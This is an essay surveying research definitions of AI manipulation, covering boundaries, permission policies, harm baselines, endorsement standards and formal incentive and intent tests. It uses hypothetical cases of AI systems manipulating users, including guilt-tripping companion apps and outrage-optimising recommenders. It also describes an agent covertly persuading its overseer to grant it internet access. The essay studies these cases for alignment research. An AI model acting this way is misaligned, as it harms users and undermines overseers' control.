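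*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) builds the strongest case on the premise that a person's goals are unsettled and a conversation can change them. If so, anyone who wants to say that an AI system changed those goals improperly needs a baseline. Byrnes considers several baselines and finds fault with all of them.

One test compares the person with how she would have been if the system had done nothing. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, proposed this as a stopgap, while admitting that it penalises good counsel along with manipulation and would discourage even a chat about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse, since plain facts also change what people want. Harms reasonably answers that hearing a shop is closed changes someone's plans but not what she ultimately values. Much everyday advice is similar.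 But his proposal would still discourage conversations that change people's values for the better.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve does not help, because a successfully brainwashed person will say yes. One could instead ask what the person would conclude after ideal reflection with unlimited time. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result and does not know how to train a system to be guided by it. Tarsney uses a more modest standard of this type.

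Byrnes then explains why the distinction feels so clear anyway. When someone lies to us about what a button does and we press it, we attribute the press to the liar's will and not to our own. According to Byrnes, this way of thinking assumes that nothing causes a person's will. But every decision has earlier causes, and the better a system can predict people's decisions, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really the person's own. The only remaining difference between "counsel" and "manipulation" is whether we approve of the influence. He concludes that an AI system with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation might gradually shift people's norms to suit the goal while classifying everything it did as helpful counsel.

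This is a serious argument, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Many useful distinctions have unclear borders. One reader of the essay points out that some cases are clear-cut, and a death threat and a bus timetable are both easy to classify even when somebody's values are unsettled. Unclear borders matter most when a capable system is searching for behaviour that technically complies with the rule, because that search leads to borderline cases. This is the situation Byrnes is worried about. An overseer who samples conversations from a system that is not trying to get past her can tolerate many borderline cases.

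Another commenter thinks the distinction can probably be drawn, at least in principle. The commenter argues that any general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on these must not hijack each other, or nothing would get done. Some workable relation of non-manipulation must therefore exist, though the commenter concedes that this does not tell us what it is. People also differ from these parts in an important way, because nobody has given them the kind of assignment that lets the rest of the system treat a part's departure from it as interference.

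### A boundary around the person

Some researchers hope to avoid value judgements by treating manipulation as a kind of trespass. They use the idea of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of something from the outside. For example, light from a lamp affects a person's brain only through her eyes. If we knew exactly what her senses were registering, also knowing about the lamp would not help us predict what her brain will do next.

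Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* makes this precise. He divides the world into the environment (E), a person's insides (V), the part of her boundary through which she perceives (P) and the part through which she acts (A). "Infiltration" at any moment is then the quantity

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where the primes mark the next moment. The formula measures how much the environment reveals about what the person will be like and do next, once we already know her present insides, actions and perceptions. If the answer is nothing, the boundary is intact. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language summary of Critch's work, defines violations of a person's boundary as infiltration across it. One of its examples of leakage is a virus, which can affect someone without her having any say.

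A reader of a post by Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposes defining manipulation in the same way. The post, part of a series on the causal foundations of safe AI, discusses a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and gives appeals to a user's biases and emotions as examples of covert means. The reader objects that anything might appeal to somebody's biases, so only social norms could determine what counts as covert, whereas infiltration is supposed to be objective. This is a good objection to the examples but a weaker one to covertness itself, which depends on what the user knows.

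Infiltration does not measure manipulation. Tonya hears a guilt trip just as she hears a weather forecast, and neither involves infiltration. The same goes for true stories about plane crashes and for the agent that asks its overseer for more access. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asks for examples of violations that do not pierce a boundary, and nearly all manipulation by conversation would qualify. A commenter on the plain-language summary makes the same point in security terms, saying that it is not very reassuring to know that an attacker can reach you only through the front door.

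Critch also says that crossing a boundary is not a violation if it accords with the other party's decision rule, as when two single-celled organisms both open up to exchange DNA. Manipulation might then be influence that does not accord with a person's decision rule. But Critch's rule describes how an organism actually decides, and he says explicitly that it does not measure how well. If Tonya reliably gives in to guilt, then giving in is part of her rule, and Irving's guilt trip accords with it. To count the guilt trip as manipulation, we would need to know how she ought to decide, which is the value judgement the boundary was meant to replace.

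There is also some dispute about whether the boundary is objective. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports Demski's argument that a blanket made of fixed regions of space cannot follow a creature that moves, though he later stopped endorsing a post that made this case. A blanket also depends on which variables a modeller includes. These problems may have technical solutions, but the problem about the front door does not seem to have one.

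### Influence without permission

Computer security offers a different model, based on permissions. When someone opens a file, the computer checks whether their account has permission, regardless of whether reading the file is good for anybody. The same action can be routine for one employee and a breach for another, even if it does no harm. One could treat influence the same way, by specifying which influence a system may have on whom and flagging the rest.

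This handles some cases that the other definitions handle poorly. A tutor system's policy might let it choose the order of exercises and praise correct answers, so ordinary teaching would not trigger an alarm. A policy for an agent inside a company might forbid it to argue for changes to its own permissions. An agent that gave its overseer sound and honest reasons to grant it internet access would then trigger an alarm, although Kenton and colleagues' definition does not cover this case.

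The approach also allows for consent. The reader who insisted on clear-cut cases notes that people can agree in advance to influence that would otherwise be manipulative, and that we then call it therapy or life coaching. For example, a user could authorise an app to make her feel bad about skipping the gym. This answers part of Byrnes's argument, because it requires only a record of what she agreed to and when, not an account of what she really wants.

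Whether a policy removes the value judgement depends on how it is worded. A reviewer enforcing a ban on messages after a goodbye need not judge what counts as manipulation, because whoever wrote the ban already has. If a rule forbids "exploiting vulnerabilities", reviewers have to make that judgement for each conversation. They can apply a policy neutrally only to the extent that its terms describe things they can observe, and such terms tend to match manipulation poorly. The ban on messages after a goodbye, for example, would flag a warning that the user's payment had failed, but miss a guilt trip sent just before the goodbye.

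Conversation is also harder to police than a filing system. Opening a file is a discrete event, and a computer can check each request before granting access. Answering a question is permitted nearly everywhere, and most manipulation consists of answering questions in a certain way. The closest parallel in security is an employee who misuses legitimate access, which permissions alone do little to prevent. Security engineers often forbid everything a policy does not expressly allow, but nobody could list in advance all the acceptable things a chatbot might say.

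The value judgement therefore passes to whoever writes the policy, which is still an improvement in some respects. They make it once, before anyone knows which cases will come up, and can publish it for others to criticise. Two reviewers who disagree about an alarm can check what the policy permits instead of arguing about how guilty Tonya should feel. But this check only establishes whether the influence was permitted, not whether it was manipulative, because a policy can permit a guilt trip or fail to permit an honest argument.

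Permission can also be a product of manipulation. If a companion app may do whatever its users agree to, it has an incentive to manipulate them into agreeing. Computer systems prevent a similar problem by not letting ordinary accounts grant themselves administrator powers. A policy on influence would need an equivalent safeguard, such as a rule that only people who never talk to the system can change the policy. This is feasible for a company protecting its own engineers, who also have the most to lose from a lax policy. But if the company behind a companion app writes the policy, it can authorise every tactic that keeps users from logging off, and the monitor will then report no unauthorised influence.

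## Definitions that require harm

A company that writes its own policy on influence can permit tactics that hurt its users. A harm-based definition avoids this problem, because a guilt trip can hurt someone even if the policy permits it. But researchers count different things as harm, which affects how much their definitions include.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm follows from what a person comes to believe or do, as when an AI system convinces someone that he has no friends and he then hurts himself. Process harm is in the influence itself, as when it bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits her mental shortcuts. In this scheme, rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. Manipulation always does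 process harm and sometimes does outcome harm too.

Akbulut and colleagues use the same distinction. In their account, manipulation leads to outcome harm only if it changes a person's belief or behaviour in a way that goes against their interests.

If manipulation always does process harm, a definition that counts process harm as harm excludes no cases of manipulation. Suppose a reviewer has found 100 manipulative conversations, and her manager asks her to keep only the harmful ones. She keeps all 100 if process harm counts, but perhaps only 12 if there must be a bad outcome. When process harm counts, calling manipulation harmful expresses disapproval but doesn't help anyone identify it. The reviewer found the conversations by looking for influence that undermines reasoning, much as she would under Kenton and colleagues' definition, and she had to make the same judgements about what good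 reasoning is. The useful contrast is therefore between outcome-based definitions, which require a bad outcome, and definitions that do not.

El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. They also say that people agree more widely about the harm in manipulative processes than about some harmful outcomes. That may be true of manipulation in general, but people agree less when they have to say which influences are manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues find it hard to separate rational persuasion from manipulation in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same session.

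They also argue that process harm tends to cause outcome harm, because someone who cannot reason well about a choice is more likely to choose badly. This is plausible, but Akbulut and colleagues found in their experiment that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it influenced people. An evaluator who cares about outcomes therefore cannot rely on counting manipulative cues.

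### Better off without it

To say that influence had a bad outcome, we have to compare the outcome with something. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the account in the first section, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They measure harm as the average of

max(0, U_default − U_actual)

where U is how good an outcome is for the person. U_actual is what she got. U_default is what she would have got if the agent had taken some default action, and the average covers the different ways that might have gone. Taking the maximum with zero prevents benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others.

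Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. But the mild treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while the risky treatment does this to 10% of patients. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the mild treatment and 0.1 for the risky one. Similarly, two companion apps could leave their users equally happy on average even though one of them makes some lonely people much worse off.

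An ordinary trial would not reveal the difference, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore need a causal model of what the action does to each person. Such models exist for some drugs, but probably nobody has a reliable one for how conversations affect a person's life.

Even with a perfect model, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a user's welfare is 6 out of 10 with a video platform's recommender. It would be 5 if the platform showed her videos at random, and 7 if she did not use the platform at all. The recommender benefited her by 1 compared with the random feed, but harmed her by 1 compared with no platform. An outcome-based definition could therefore count the recommender as manipulative under one baseline but not the other, although the videos she saw and her resulting welfare were the same.

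In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues mention several possible baselines, including a random feed, no platform at all, a competitor's recommender, and a feed that shows the newest items first. The platform would presumably argue for the random feed, and its critics for no platform.

Richens and colleagues let whoever asks the question choose the default, just as medical researchers choose what to compare a new drug with, and they regard this as a strength of their definition. But in some of their examples, they use ideas about duty to choose the default. If a doctor fails to give the standard treatment and the patient dies, they take treatment as the default, so the doctor harmed the patient. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, they take doing nothing as the default, so the passer-by did not harm him. Likewise, whether a recommender harmed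 a user may depend on what we think the platform owed her.

The comparison can also give the wrong answer when the default is clear. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the simple comparison implies that Alice did not harm Bob, because he would have lost the clubs anyway. A company that makes a companion app could use the same defense if its users would otherwise have gone to a rival app that manipulates them just as much.

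Richens and colleagues reply that we can ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, in which case Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had done nothing. But they do not think we should always ignore such effects. They compare a thief who takes one dollar from Bob, which stops another thief from taking two, with someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. They say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter, in the sense that matters morally, did not. Yet both stories have the same causal model, so we cannot use the model to decide which effects to ignore.

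Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm relative to a default level of welfare. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes her welfare to be lower than the default. If we set the default at 7, the recommender harmed the user, because she has 6 and could have had 7 without the platform. If we set the default at 5.5, the recommender did not harm her. Beckers and colleagues welcome disagreement about the default, since it explains why people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising him. This explanation seems right, but an evaluator still has to choose a default. They quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions.

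### Natural shifts and delicate state

Some researchers have looked for a baseline that does not depend on what a platform owes its users. The simplest is how the person was before, but this makes every change suspect, including what she learns from reading the news. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a baseline of "natural preference shifts", or how a user's tastes would have changed without interference from the recommender. Ideally, this baseline would show how her tastes would develop if she could see and take in everything on offer. Since nobody can do that, they approximate it with a feed of random items.

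Their measure estimates how much a user would have valued the items she chose with the real recommender if her tastes had developed under the random feed. Suppose she now happily spends her evenings watching conspiracy videos. If she would have found them dull after a few months of random videos, the measure suggests that the recommender has changed her tastes in a way that deserves a closer look.

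They tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when they judged its items by the users' current tastes, but −1.09 when they judged them by the tastes those users would have had under a random feed. They then trained a recommender that also earned reward for suiting the users' original and natural tastes, and the two scores became 5.28 and 4.57. This shows that designers can keep a recommender near a chosen baseline, at least in simulation. It does not show that the baseline was a good one, because the score that improved was part of the training reward.

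The random feed also changed the simulated users' tastes, but in the opposite direction from the recommender. If those tastes had been political, the recommender might have moved people to the right and the random feed to the left, and the leftward shift would not be neutral just because it was called natural. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues claim only that changes close to the baseline are fairly safe, and accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. A year later, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that such design choices involve a hidden value judgement, since people might also become more polarised without any recommender.

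Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid saying which changes are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a goal for it and deliberately trying to influence it can easily do damage. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, because there may be no proper ranking of them, or because it would be wrong to build one into a machine. The researchers propose training a system with rewards calculated as if the user had the beliefs she would have had if the system had taken a default action. The system then gains nothing by changing her beliefs.

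An advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide which political beliefs are best. But designers must still choose the default action and decide which parts of a person are delicate. If they treated a pupil's beliefs about maths as delicate, a tutoring system would receive no reward for teaching her maths.

The method also allows side effects, because a system with no incentive to change someone's beliefs may still change them while pursuing another goal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, which means that influence nobody is aiming for must be unlikely to do damage. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem.

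### What a person would endorse

Another approach lets the person supply the standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. But the platform may not want to respect those answers if it earns more when people stay longer, and users may not know enough to answer well.

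In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice away from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has been given all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and enough time to think about it. Tarsney does not assume that she understands the information or reasons well.

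The question is what a better-informed version of the person would endorse for her actual self. For example, a patient who had studied all the evidence might see no need for a second opinion but still think that her less informed self should get one.

Tarsney leaves out mental states partly because it is controversial whether AI systems have any, and partly because a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever is going on inside it. If a political campaign uses a language model to write a different text message to each voter, some messages may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing or intending it.

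Tarsney rejects definitions based on objective harm because he does not want AI systems to be paternalistic. If manipulation meant leading people to choices that are bad for them, a system could exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise without manipulating anyone. Someone would also have to decide what is good for people, and he expects that AI systems would promote the values of their developers or regulators.

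Tarsney's own definitions do not fully exclude the exaggeration either. If a person would endorse exercising if she knew the facts, exaggerating the benefits moves her towards that choice, so it isn't manipulative. But it is deceptive, because he defines deception separately as moving someone's beliefs away from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

The two definitions are therefore most useful together. In the restaurant example from the previous section, the honest reviews did not deceive the diner about restaurant B, but they were manipulative with respect to her choice because she would have endorsed B if she had known everything.

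Evaluators could test this standard by comparing what people choose without the system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse after studying the question at length. Suppose 60% of people choose a fixed-rate mortgage on their own, 35% choose one after talking to a bank's chatbot, and 70% endorse one after a week with all the relevant material. The chatbot has then moved choices 25 percentage points away from what people endorse after study. However, as with the two medical treatments, overall percentages can hide the fact that a system misled some people if it helped more people than it harmed.

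Tarsney expects that such tests would also take thousands of hours of human work for each model, and developers can cheaply produce many variants. He suggests using the results of slow human research to train other AI systems to detect misleading statements and supply the missing context.

Tarsney's standard is close to neutral in application, because the person herself decides what to endorse. But someone else has to decide which information is relevant, how much time is enough, and what order to present the material in. The survey about communist journalists suggests that order can change people's answers. If a person would endorse different choices depending on which evidence she read first, the standard does not determine which of them counts.

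The standard also keeps as its baseline what the person would have chosen if the speaker had said nothing. Suppose a saver would, on informed reflection, rank an index fund first, a savings account second and a speculative token last. If a chatbot frightens her into opening the savings account when she was about to buy the token, it has not manipulated her under this standard. The same message would be manipulative if she was about to buy the index fund. Many people would call the tactic manipulative in both cases.

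Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, criticises Tarsney for defining deception only in terms of behaviour. Berger argues that such definitions include fairly simple and less dangerous forms of deception, and that researchers can learn little from them about what to look for inside a model. Berger's alternative requires a system to have something like beliefs and desires, in a sense so minimal that even a thermostat has them.

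The criticism also applies to manipulation. A model that repeats a common mistake about mortgages could get the same score as one that misleads borrowers in pursuit of a goal. That is fine for an evaluator who only wants to know how many borrowers chose badly, but the difference between the models matters a great deal for predicting what they will do next.

### What outcomes include and miss

The table applies outcome harm and Tarsney's standard to the six cases from the first section. The baseline is what would have happened without the influence.

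| Case | Outcome harm to the person? | Manipulative on Tarsney's standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic smoking warnings | No, if the smoker quits | Not if the smoker would endorse quitting |
| Opt-out organ donation | Probably not | Only if the person would endorse opting out |
| Maths tutor | No | No |
| Emotional story | Usually not | Usually not |
| True plane crashes | Yes, if the traveller misses a worthwhile trip | Yes, if she would endorse flying |
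| Request for more access | Not to the overseer | Depends on what counts as available information |

Both approaches exclude the smoking warnings and most stories, which Kenton and colleagues' definition tends to count as manipulation. The request for more access is harder to classify, because any damage may affect people other than the overseer. Akbulut and colleagues ask only whether the change is against the person's own interests. El-Sayed and colleagues also count harm to others, and one of their examples is a system that manipulates someone into attacking another person. Their definition would include damage from the internet access, but an evaluator would have to predict that damage to act before it occurred.

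Tarsney's definition may not cover this case, although he worries about it. Semi-ideal conditions include only information available to humanity, so they would exclude a plan that the system had told nobody about. The overseer might read everything on the public record, think it over for a week and still endorse granting access. The conversation would then not count as manipulative, even though the overseer would have refused if he had known the plan. Tarsney could fix this by also including any information the system has, but evaluators would then need to find out what that information is, which is close to the problem he hoped to avoid.

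A definition that requires actual outcome harm also misses failed attempts, which Tarsney's standard can include. Neither approach handles slow influence well. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a system can influence someone over many conversations, in steps too small to notice. By the time the person is visibly worse off, it may be impossible to tell which conversations caused the harm.

Some harm is also spread too thinly to detect in any one person. Suppose an app's flattery leads each of 10 million users to spend one minute a day that they later regret. Each user loses little, but the total is about 167,000 hours a day. One reason Akbulut and colleagues give for studying outcomes short of serious harm is that small harms may add up.

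A definition that relies on outcomes alone would also count honest advice as manipulation if it led to harm. An AI system might give someone good reasons to eat a healthier diet, and she might then develop an eating disorder. Someone else might follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can do harm in such cases, but they do not call it manipulation.

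Tarsney's standard avoids part of this problem, since one unlucky listener does not show how a statement tends to affect people. But it would still count an honest adviser as manipulative if he misled most of his listeners because of gaps in his knowledge. A definition could avoid the error completely by requiring a manipulative process as well as a bad outcome. Evaluators would then have to judge both how people ought to reason and what is good for them.

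Still, looking at outcomes has advantages. Suppose an audit finds flattery in 100,000 conversations, where it harms nobody, and false deadlines in 200 conversations about loans, where 50 borrowers lose £1,000 each. Counting manipulative conversations would make flattery look 500 times as serious as the false deadlines, but counting losses would lead the auditors to start with the loans, as a small team surely should. Requiring a bad outcome also avoids classifying ghost stories and harmless compliments as manipulation.

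An outcome-based approach is easiest to apply when almost everyone agrees that the outcome is bad. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that it works well in clear-cut cases, such as developers' rules against content that may encourage self-harm. A reviewer can apply such a rule without deciding whether the content bypasses anyone's reasoning.

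## Formal definitions based on incentive and intent

To apply a harm-based definition, someone has to judge what is good for the person, or at least find out what she would endorse. Incentive-based definitions depend instead on the system's reward, and intent-based definitions on its reasons for acting. Researchers have formalized both mathematically, so we can calculate which behaviour counts as manipulation under each.

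### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study incentives. Each diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its reward, and other relevant facts. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a node into the decision means that the system knows that node's value when it chooses.

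One of their examples is a recommender that earns reward when a user clicks. It uses a model of her opinions to pick posts. The posts affect her clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others, and indirectly, by changing her opinions. The designers want the system to show her things she likes, but they do not want it to polarise her so that her clicks become easier to predict.

A system has what Everitt and colleagues call an "instrumental control incentive" on a fact, such as the user's opinions, if its reward depends on how its decision affects that fact. The test has three steps:

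1. Find the decision that earns the most reward on average.
2. Keep that decision, but suppose the user's opinions turn out as they would have after a different decision.
3. Check whether the expected reward changes. If it does, the system has a control incentive on her opinions.

In symbols, the incentive exists if

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward, X is the fact, and X_d is the value that the fact would take after the other decision, d. If several ways of deciding are equally good, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

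Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a fact exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that fact, to the reward. The user's opinions after she has seen the posts lie on such a chain. The recommender would get more reward if it could choose her original opinions, but they are not on such a chain because its decision can't affect them.

An evaluator can use a diagram to rule out an incentive, because without a chain there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A chain shows only that some numbers would produce an incentive, not that one exists or how strong it is. The evaluator also needs to know what affects what, but designers often know part of this already because they chose the reward and the information the system receives.

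The diagram also suggests a repair: designers could reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, instead of her real clicks. This removes the chain through her opinions, but the recommender is still rewarded for showing posts she would have liked. The repair fails if the separate model learns from clicks that earlier posts had already influenced, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training that model to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own.

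### A recommender and a tutor

Suppose a recommender chooses which of two posts to show a user now and collects further clicks from her later. One of the posts would make her angrier, and angry users click more.

| Post | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outrage | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

If the recommender earns reward only for the present step, it shows the plain post, because 1 is more than 0.8. It has no control incentive on the user's mood, because her later mood does not affect the reward. If it earns reward for the sum, it shows the outrage post. It then has a control incentive on her mood, because the sum would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 if the outrage post left her calm.

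The test cannot tell teaching from manipulation. Suppose the system is a maths tutor, rewarded for the number of questions a pupil answers correctly. A page of revision replaces the plain post, and a new topic replaces the outrage post. The pupil makes more mistakes at first on the new topic, but learns something and then does much better. The numbers and the diagram are the same as before, so the test finds the same incentive. If a designer removed that incentive by rewarding only the present step, the tutor would always set revision.

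*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar pair of cases. In the first, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He currently rates each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate a step without them at −100 and a step with them at 100. In the second case, which has the same ratings, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energised Diana wants them even for times when she is tired.

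Over three steps, a system that adds up the ratings a person gives at each step gets 30 if it leaves Bob or Diana alone, and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if it influences them. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the recommender to convert Bob, and no rule based only on these numbers can distinguish the two cases.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends on what the model leaves out. Adding that Diana hired the trainer to nudge her, and that Bob did not ask to be nudged, would separate the cases, but on the basis of consent rather than incentive. They also doubt that anyone could list every such fact in advance for a system that talks to people about any topic.

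### Where incentive and influence come apart

Even if we set teaching aside, having an incentive to influence someone is different from influencing her. Suppose the outrage post earns only 1.1 later, for a total of 1.9. The recommender then shows the plain post. But it would still gain if the user became angry for some other reason, since the plain post would then earn 1 + 1.1 = 2.1. By Everitt and colleagues' test, the recommender therefore has a control incentive on her mood. It still doesn't try to change her mood, because doing so would gain it only 0.1 later, and the outrage post earns 0.2 less than the plain post at first.

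Conversely, a recommender can damage a user's trust without having a control incentive on it. Suppose ordinary content earns a reward of 1 per step, while clickbait earns 1.2 but disappoints the user, who then trusts the site less and clicks half as much at the next step. A recommender rewarded only for the present step shows the clickbait. One rewarded for both steps would avoid it, because clickbait followed by ordinary content earns 1.7 in total, while ordinary content at both steps earns 2.

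Carroll, Foote and colleagues instead say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. If we treat the plain post as doing nothing, and anger and lost trust as changes in preferences, the two definitions disagree about two of the three examples.

| Example | What the system shows | Everitt and colleagues' test | Carroll, Foote and colleagues' test |
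|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage earns 2 later | Outrage post | Incentive | Incentive |
| Outrage earns 1.1 later | Plain post | Incentive | No incentive |
| Clickbait, later reward ignored | Clickbait | No incentive | Incentive |

Evaluators who agree to use an incentive-based definition could therefore still disagree about the clickbait. Their choice should depend on what they need to know. A designer deciding what to reward would want to know about the weak incentive in the second row, because a small change in the numbers could make the system act on it. A monitor who reads what the system shows people would care more about the third row.

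The clickbait case also explains why researchers have disagreed about training systems to look only one step ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find merit on both sides. A system that looks further ahead can discover more kinds of influence and has more time to gain reward from them, but it also loses reward when its influence later backfires. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

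Both tests also assume that the system has found the best decision. A real recommender may never have tried an outrage post during training, in which case the incentive exists but doesn't affect what it recommends. Conversely, a language model can copy a guilt trip from a novel without having any incentive to influence people. An incentive of this kind is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. It is more useful for deciding which systems to monitor than for determining what they have done.

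### A formal account of intent

Intent is closer to what people usually mean when they accuse someone of manipulation. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues wrote that there had been some progress in formalising incentives, but that nobody knew how to do the same for an AI system that is trying to do something. An account of intent for agents in general already existed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that we know how likely the agent thinks each outcome is and how much it values each one. They then give three definitions:

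1. An agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to turn out better.
2. It intended to affect something by the action if it would have had no reason to prefer the action once that thing was settled anyway.
3. It intended a particular result if it intended to affect the thing in question, thought the result possible, and expected no other possible result to be better.

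The central condition is the second. Let a be the action, O the thing affected, and EU expected utility, or how good the agent expects things to be on average. The condition requires that

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as it would be after a)

for at least one alternative action a′. In the first recommender example, the outrage post earns 2.8. If the user were going to become angry anyway, the plain post would earn 1 + 2 = 3, so the recommender would have no reason to show the outrage post. By this test it intended to affect her mood.

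The test also gives sensible answers for the other recommenders. The one that shows the plain post because outrage wouldn't increase its reward has an incentive to make the user angry, but no intent to. The one that shows clickbait does not intend to damage her trust, because clickbait would still bring more reward in the present step even if her trust were already gone. But the maths tutor intends to change what the pupil knows, just as the first recommender intends to change the user's mood. Replacing incentive with intent therefore removes some false alarms, but the test still flags teaching.

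Testing outcomes one at a time can miss intent when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. He would plant it even if Rufus were sure to survive, and even if Sibella were, so testing each death separately suggests that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the test to fix several outcomes together, provided that no smaller group would suffice. A companion app that gains both when a user stays and when she subscribes may need to be tested this way.

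This account has the advantage of including failed attempts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who operates on a cancer patient intending to save his life, even though the patient dies. Similarly, an AI agent that argues for internet access may intend to persuade its overseer whether or not he agrees. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "intends" sounds wrong when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but doesn't intend to, and the same may be true of a chatbot whose guilt trips work on one user in fifty. An overseer would want to know about that chatbot whether or not "intends" is the right word.

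### Choices in applying the intent test

The account needs no view about what is good for the person influenced, but it does leave some choices to the evaluator.

Which outcomes an agent counts as intending depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both the pay and impressing her if the alternative was having no job, but only impressing her if it was another job with the same pay. Similarly, a sales chatbot might frighten a customer into buying expensive insurance when a calm pitch would have sold her a basic policy. Compared with saying nothing, the chatbot intended both to sell her insurance and to make it the expensive kind, but compared with the calm pitch, it intended only to make it the expensive kind.

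Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the comparison may include what society sees as the moral choice. In one of their examples, a rescuer saves George instead of Tom and Jim because saving two people would ruin his new shoes. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we can conclude that he intended to save George, but not that he intended to keep his shoes clean. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, we can conclude that he intended to keep his shoes clean. This seems right, but to reach that conclusion an evaluator must decide what the rescuer ought to have considered, which is much like choosing a baseline for harm.

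The evaluator must also decide which facts to represent as separate variables in the model. Suppose a companion app sends a message that makes a user feel guilty for leaving, and her guilt keeps her online and distresses her. If guilt and distress are separate variables, the app intended the guilt but not the distress, since it would have sent the message even if she had felt no distress. If one variable covers both, the app intended to distress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner encounter this problem in a version of the trolley case in which a man's body stops a runaway trolley. Whether someone who diverts the trolley towards him intends his death depends on whether the model separates hitting him from killing him.

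The definition can still be useful despite these choices, because an evaluator can publish her model and list of alternatives before looking at any conversations, and others can check whether a different list would change the result. But a company could choose a list that makes its product look innocent, so it should not be the only one choosing the list.

### Accidents, copying and carelessness

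If a system tries a message at random during training and happens to frighten a user into staying, it did not expect the message to do better than the alternatives, so the first condition for intent fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar human case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. While driving to his uncle's house to kill him, Louis becomes agitated and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him that way.

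The random message can count as manipulation immediately under a definition that doesn't require intent. If the definition requires intent, the message would count only once the system had learned to expect the reward, by which time many more users may have received it.

Requiring intent also excludes guilt trips that a model merely copies from its training text. The model's most likely next words would be the same even if the user were guaranteed to stay, provided that nothing in the conversation mentioned the guarantee, so getting her to stay was not the reason for the message. The message may still affect her as much as a calculated one.

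Carelessness is perhaps the more troubling omission. Suppose a travel app shows true stories about plane crashes because people click on them, and some readers cancel their trips. The app would show the stories even if nobody cancelled, so on this account it did not intend the cancellations, even if it predicted every one.

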